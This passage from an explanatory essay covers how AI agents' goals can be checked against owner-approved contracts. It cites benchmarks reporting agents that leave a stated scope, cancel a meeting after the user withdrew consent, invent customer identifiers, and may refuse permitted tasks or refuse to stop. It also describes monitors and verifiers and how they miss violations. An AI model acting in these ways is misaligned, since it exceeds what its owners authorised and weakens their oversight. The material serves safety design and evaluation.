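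The test doesn't check the explanation. If the robot wrongly concludes that the lab no longer needs the sample, it may drop the delivery and pursue `(robot-at pharmacy)` instead. That goal passes the test because it is on the list, even though the sample never arrives.

### Which changes need a new test

A goal goes through several changes between its formulation and its completion or abandonment. Most of them need some kind of check, but not always a membership test:

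| Change | Courier example | Check needed |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | The robot proposes `(at sample ward)` | Membership test |
| Selection | It takes the medicine first and the sample later | Membership test again, if the goal has been waiting |
| Division into subgoals | It plans for `(holding sample)` first | Comparison with the original goal |
| Change | It replaces "sample in the lab" with "robot in the lab" | Comparison with the original request, and a membership test |
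| Delegation | It hands the delivery to a second robot | Membership test for the second robot |
| Resumption | It continues after two hours of charging | Membership test from the current state |
| Abandonment | A nurse cancels the delivery | None for permission, but a safe way to stop |
| Completion | The sample is in the lab | Confirmation that the goal is true |

The system should test a goal again when selecting it, because the hospital may have removed its entry from the list while the goal was queued. Selection can also cause harm that testing each goal separately doesn't detect. If the robot always chooses medicine deliveries first, the sample may wait all day, even though each choice is permitted.

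Abandoning a goal doesn't need permission because it doesn't let the robot do anything new. But it can leave the robot holding a sample, so the owners have to decide how the robot should stop. Zhu and Wang's system handles cancellation similarly. Cancelling a goal removes its future actions but doesn't count as completing the task, and any recovery goal has to pass its own check.

### Proving which goals an agent adopts

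Designers can prove in advance which goals some kinds of agent will adopt. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores its beliefs, the goals it might pursue and the plans it has committed to as explicit data, and written rules determine how these change. A model checker can run the rules on every possible series of observations and search for one that leads the agent to adopt a goal it shouldn't.

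Suppose that in each cycle the courier robot observes whether a sample is waiting and whether its label is correct. Under one rule, it adopts the goal `(at sample lab)` when it believes that a sample is waiting and that the label is correct. It drops the goal once it has delivered the sample. There are four combinations of beliefs, and the goal can be active or inactive, which gives eight states. One is impossible because the robot can't hold both beliefs without adopting the goal, so the model checker has seven states to examine.

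The hospital might want to prove two statements, where G again means "always":

- G(the robot adopts the goal → it believes the label is correct)
- G(the goal is active → the robot believes the label is correct)

The first statement is true, but the second is false because the ward may report a labelling mistake after the robot has adopted the goal, and no rule requires the robot to drop it. If the hospital adds such a rule, five states remain and both statements are true. A membership test would not have revealed the missing rule, because the goal itself is permitted.

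These statements concern what the robot believes. If its scanner reads a wrong label as correct, the robot delivers a mislabelled sample while following its rules, and the proof is still valid. Engineers therefore have to measure the scanner's accuracy separately. They may also exclude combinations of observations they consider impossible, such as seeing the robot in two places at once, to keep the search small. The proof then holds only if the sensors never produce those combinations.

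The method needs goals and rules that a program can read. Language-model agents usually don't store either in this form, so they need a check outside the agent.

### A contract for the whole task

Zhu and Wang's system is a check of this kind. Before the agent starts, a person or a trusted service approves a root contract for the task. The contract can use only facts, actions and resources from a fixed, finite vocabulary. The agent's written explanations don't give it any authority. A contract for delivering the sample might look like this:

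| Part of the contract | Courier example |
|---|---|
| Initial state | Robot and medicine in the pharmacy, sample in the ward |
| Permitted sequences | Drive to the ward and pick up the sample, then either take it to the lab and drop it there, or drop it in the ward |
| Forbidden states | Robot in the pharmacy with the sample |
| Closing condition | Sample in the lab or the ward, hand empty |
| Resources | The sample, but not the medicine |
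| Obligations | None here, but scanning the label could be one |

The beginning of a permitted sequence is also permitted, so the robot doesn't break the contract while it is partway through one. The closing condition is already true at the start, but the system can't close the task until the robot has completed one of the permitted sequences.

Below the contract, the agent builds a goal graph. Each subgoal has one parent and records what would complete it, which sequences of actions it could lead to, and which resources it needs. The agent can propose to add a subgoal, replace one, delegate one to another worker or combine several. Each proposal must come with evidence that a program can check, and it takes effect only if it meets seven conditions:

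1. The evidence refers to this exact change and the current version of the graph.
2. The new goal belongs to the same root task, and its parent is active.
3. Every sequence of actions it could lead to is one that its parent and the contract still permit.
4. None of these sequences passes through a forbidden state or breaks a condition that the active goals have to maintain.
5. The new goal needs no resources beyond its parent's and keeps every obligation that the agent hasn't yet met.
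6. Completing the new goal and any remaining work satisfies the parent's closing condition.
7. The policy and the relevant facts haven't changed since the agent prepared the evidence.

In symbols, the third condition is

K_new ⊆ K_parent ∩ t⁻¹L

Here K_new is the set of sequences that the new goal could lead to, K_parent is the set that its parent allows, *t* is the sequence of actions carried out so far, and t⁻¹L is the set of continuations of *t* that the contract allows. This resembles the earlier test for stronger goals, but it compares whole sequences of actions instead of final states.

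Suppose the robot has driven to the ward and picked up the sample. The contract now allows it to take the sample to the lab or put it back, which leads to these decisions:

| Proposed subgoal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Take the sample to the lab | Allow | It is one of the two remaining sequences |
| Put the sample back in the ward | Allow | It is the other one |
| Store the sample in the pharmacy | Deny | The contract contains no such sequence |
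| Take the sample to the lab, using evidence from before the ward corrected the label | Reauthorize | A relevant fact has changed |
| Take the sample to the lab while a required sensor is offline | Indeterminate | Necessary information is missing |

Only "Allow" lets the agent continue. The system runs a second check before each action that affects the outside world. The agent reserves one exact action, and the system confirms that the goal is active, the evidence is current and the action can come next. If the policy changes before the action is carried out, the reservation lapses. The software that carries out actions accepts only the reserved one, and the system then records the result and updates the remaining sequences in a single step.

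Approving two subgoals separately doesn't permit the agent to mix their actions. To combine them, it has to submit a new proposal, and the checker examines every order in which the actions could occur. Two subgoals of four actions each can be interleaved in 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 ways, and three such subgoals in 34,650. The checker examines at most 4,096 combined sequences, so it would return "Indeterminate" for the three subgoals unless the proposal restricted the order of their actions.

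### What the contract guarantees

Zhu and Wang prove that no action passing through the system can leave the contract's permitted sequences or lead to a forbidden state. They also prove that if the root task closes, its closing condition is true. Neither result guarantees that the agent will finish.

Both results depend on several assumptions. Every external action must pass through the second check, and the action carried out must be the one the system checked. The model must cover everything the actions can do. There must be only one person or organisation in charge and one root contract, so the proofs don't cover a courier that combines a nurse's task with a pharmacist's.

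They tested the system on 48 pairs of workflows. In each pair, one workflow stayed within the contract and the other drifted outside it. The table shows how six kinds of check handled the 48 drifting workflows:

| Check | Let through unnoticed | Detected only afterwards | Reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of allowed actions | 44 | 0 | 33 |
| List of actions and resources for each goal | 39 | 0 | 33 |
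| Stated purpose of each step | 39 | 0 | 33 |
| Final state only | 11 | 33 | 33 |
| Complete sequences, including past actions | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhu and Wang's full system | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full system also completed all 48 harmless workflows. The fifth row shows that checking complete sequences was enough to prevent every forbidden state. The other conditions stopped 11 more workflows: five used resources outside the contract, five relied on outdated evidence, and one combined subgoals without the necessary proof.

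This is good evidence that the program does what its definitions require. We can learn little from it about how well the system would work with real agents, because Zhu and Wang wrote the workflows themselves and no language model took part. The 48 pairs also contain only 25 different structures. Checking a proposal took a median of 84 microseconds on one computer, but it took about 140 times as long when a goal had 256 possible sequences as in the smallest case.

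The seventh condition could cause many unnecessary interruptions. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) studies guards that block an action because the state has changed, and separates changes that make the action wrong from those that don't matter. It also cites formal monitors that catch most attacks but raise an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, the hospital's 9,500 legitimate requests would cause about 2,780 false alarms a year. Zhu and Wang let the owners specify which facts are relevant, but this helps only if the owners choose them well.

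The system also depends on someone translating the original request into the right contract, and if they make a mistake, the system will enforce the wrong task.

### Must a subgoal be permitted in its own right?

The strictest rule would require every subgoal to be in the permitted set. This would stop the courier from dividing up its work. To deliver the sample in stages, it might plan first for `(robot-at ward)`, then for `(holding sample)`, and then for being in the lab with the sample. None of these is on the hospital's list. The owners could add them, but `(holding sample)` would then also be acceptable as a final goal, which the hospital doesn't want.

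Serving a permitted goal isn't enough to make a subgoal acceptable either, because that standard would allow any means that works. When the lab door is locked, for example, it would allow being in the pharmacy with the sample, which is a useful step toward `(at sample lab)`.

The third and sixth conditions in Zhu and Wang's system offer a reasonable compromise. A subgoal doesn't need its own entry, but the third condition bars it from adding any sequence of actions that the contract doesn't already allow, and the sixth requires that completing it help complete its parent. Both are necessary, because the robot could go through the pharmacy if the third were dropped, and without the sixth it could replace "sample in the lab" with "robot in the lab", drive there with the sample and count the task as finished while still holding it.

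A subgoal accepted on these terms is permitted only as part of its parent goal. If a nurse cancels the delivery, `(holding sample)` no longer has a purpose and shouldn't remain active. In Zhu and Wang's system, an agent has to resolve all of a goal's subgoals before it can cancel the goal.

This compromise is harder to use with a list of only final goals, because the list doesn't specify which sequences are acceptable. The owners also have to write rules for the means, such as the pharmacy rule. An ordinary planner can then choose any subgoal that follows the rules and keeps the original goal achievable.

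### Agents that refuse a goal

An agent can also refuse a goal that its owners permit. The main argument for allowing this is that the agent may have information that the requester and the people who wrote the permitted set lack. For example, `(at sample lab)` is permitted in general, but the courier may be able to read on the label that the sample belongs to another patient. The planner that Weld and Etzioni proposed in 1994 refuses in a narrower sense, when every plan would break a safety constraint.

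The argument against letting the agent refuse tasks is that it moves a decision from the owners to the agent. A mistaken refusal can also do harm, since an undelivered sample may delay a diagnosis. Someone could stop legitimate deliveries by giving the agent false information about the labels. Most importantly, an agent that can refuse to start a task might also refuse to stop one.

These objections are weaker if refusal can only reduce what the agent does. The courier could be allowed to decline a delivery if it gives a reason and a person can overrule it. It would not be allowed to decline a cancellation or choose another goal instead.

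*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current language-model agents refuse when they should, using 30 simulated security assessments. Each assessment had a stated objective and a written scope that listed what the agent must not do. The agent could reach the objective only by violating the scope, so the correct response was to stop without completing it. Eight models attempted each task three times without the scope and six times with it.

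| Model | Completed the task when no scope applied | Left the scope when one applied | The same, corrected for judging errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 30.0% | 22.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 65.6% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 67.8% | 57.2% | 52.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.0% | 39.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.4% | 35.0% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 39.4% | 33.1% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 13.3% | 4.4% |
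| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 24.4% | 16.5% |

Overall, agents were counted as leaving the scope in 558 of 1,440 runs (39%). Automatic tests proved 227 of these violations, because the agent submitted an answer it could not have obtained within the scope. A language model judge flagged the other 331. An expert reviewed 50 of the runs the judge flagged and found 36 real violations, so the last column of the table corrects for the judge's overcounting.

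The most capable model went outside the scope less often than five of the others, so greater capability doesn't necessarily lead to more violations. The two weakest models look relatively safe partly because they completed few tasks under any conditions. Stating the scope formally instead of in a casual message made no consistent difference.

These rates are probably higher than owners would see in ordinary use. Every task forced a choice between the objective and the scope, but most real tasks can be completed within their limits. Caldwell and colleagues tested only web security, and the models may have recognised the tasks as exercises. Even so, the strongest model's rate of 30% is too high for an owner to rely on the agent to refuse.

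### Unauthorised goals and skipped steps

An agent can also cause harm while pursuing a goal that its user did authorise. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases in a set of 596 agent logs. Booking a hotel when the user asked for a comparison is a goal violation, because the user never authorised a booking. If the user did ask for a booking, failing to confirm the final price first is a procedural violation. A step that fits both descriptions counts as a goal violation.

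Delivering medicine when a nurse only asked whether it was available would be a goal violation by the courier. Delivering a requested sample without first scanning its label would be a procedural violation. The distinction helps owners choose a remedy, because comparing the goal with the request can catch the unauthorised delivery, but catching the missing scan requires a rule about the plan.

In one of the logs, an agent misses a change of goal. A user agrees to cancel a meeting, then notices in the same message that it involves an external partner and tells the agent not to go ahead. The agent cancels it anyway. The user had authorised the goal a moment earlier, so a test that relied on that agreement would have accepted it.

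Wang and colleagues asked language models to find and classify the violations. GPT-5.5 correctly identified 55.3% of the goal violations but only 17.4% of the procedural ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified 59.6% and 12.4%. Both models failed to detect nearly half of the procedural violations and mistook about one in six for goal violations. Owners who used such a model to sort incident reports would therefore blame the permitted set for some errors that came from skipped steps.

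The models did worse when they couldn't read the whole log. When logs ended right after the first risky action, GPT-5.5 flagged 45% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 13% of the safe ones. A monitor that has to intervene during a task also sees only part of the log. People wrote or generated most of these logs to contain particular errors, so the results show how well models detect violations but not how often agents commit them.

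### What blocking costs in completed tasks

The monitor mentioned at the beginning, which stopped 94% of unsafe actions but left few tasks safely completed, comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026). The study used a benchmark in which a simulated customer asks an agent to change an airline reservation or a retail order. The agent must follow rules such as verifying the customer's identity first.

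In the strictest setup, a verifier checked each proposed action against the rules. If the verifier rejected an action, the agent could revise it, with up to three attempts. After a third rejection, the system accepted the last proposal anyway, which happened in only 28 runs. The same language model planned, acted and verified.

Dantas and colleagues attribute the low rate of safe completion to agents that look for other unsafe routes after the verifier blocks them. The results in the study don't support this explanation, because the rate was just as low without a verifier:

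| Model and domain | All completed tasks, no verifier | All completed tasks, with verifier | Safely completed, no verifier | Safely completed, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Adding the verifier raised the rate of safe completion in three of the four cases and left it unchanged in the fourth. The total number of completed tasks barely changed. The clearest drawback was the extra computation, since agents with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. The more serious problem was that these two small models rarely completed a task safely under any conditions.

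The 94% figure applies only to GPT-OSS-20B in the retail domain, where 93.7% of runs contained a violation involving invented information, such as a made-up customer identifier. Even if every run without a verifier contained such a violation, about 90% of the runs with a verifier must have contained one too. The verifier must therefore have missed many violations, unless the audit also counted attempts that the verifier had blocked. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier that only reads text struggles to tell whether an identifier is real. They recommend a program that rejects any identifier the agent didn't obtain from an earlier step.

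Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding "Very Low" because no independent study has reproduced the figures. They give the same rating to seven of the nine main claims in their review. They cite two other benchmarks, though, with a similar gap between avoiding unsafe actions and completing tasks safely. On one of them, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while following every safety rule.

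Blocking actions can increase the number of completed tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a benchmark in which small programs checked each proposed action against the database before it took effect. The blocked actions would have silently corrupted the database and made the task impossible to finish, so stopping them improved safety and task success. The courier's pharmacy rule could have a similar effect. Under the rule, a robot that puts the sample down in the pharmacy can't pick it up again, so blocking the trip there keeps the delivery possible.
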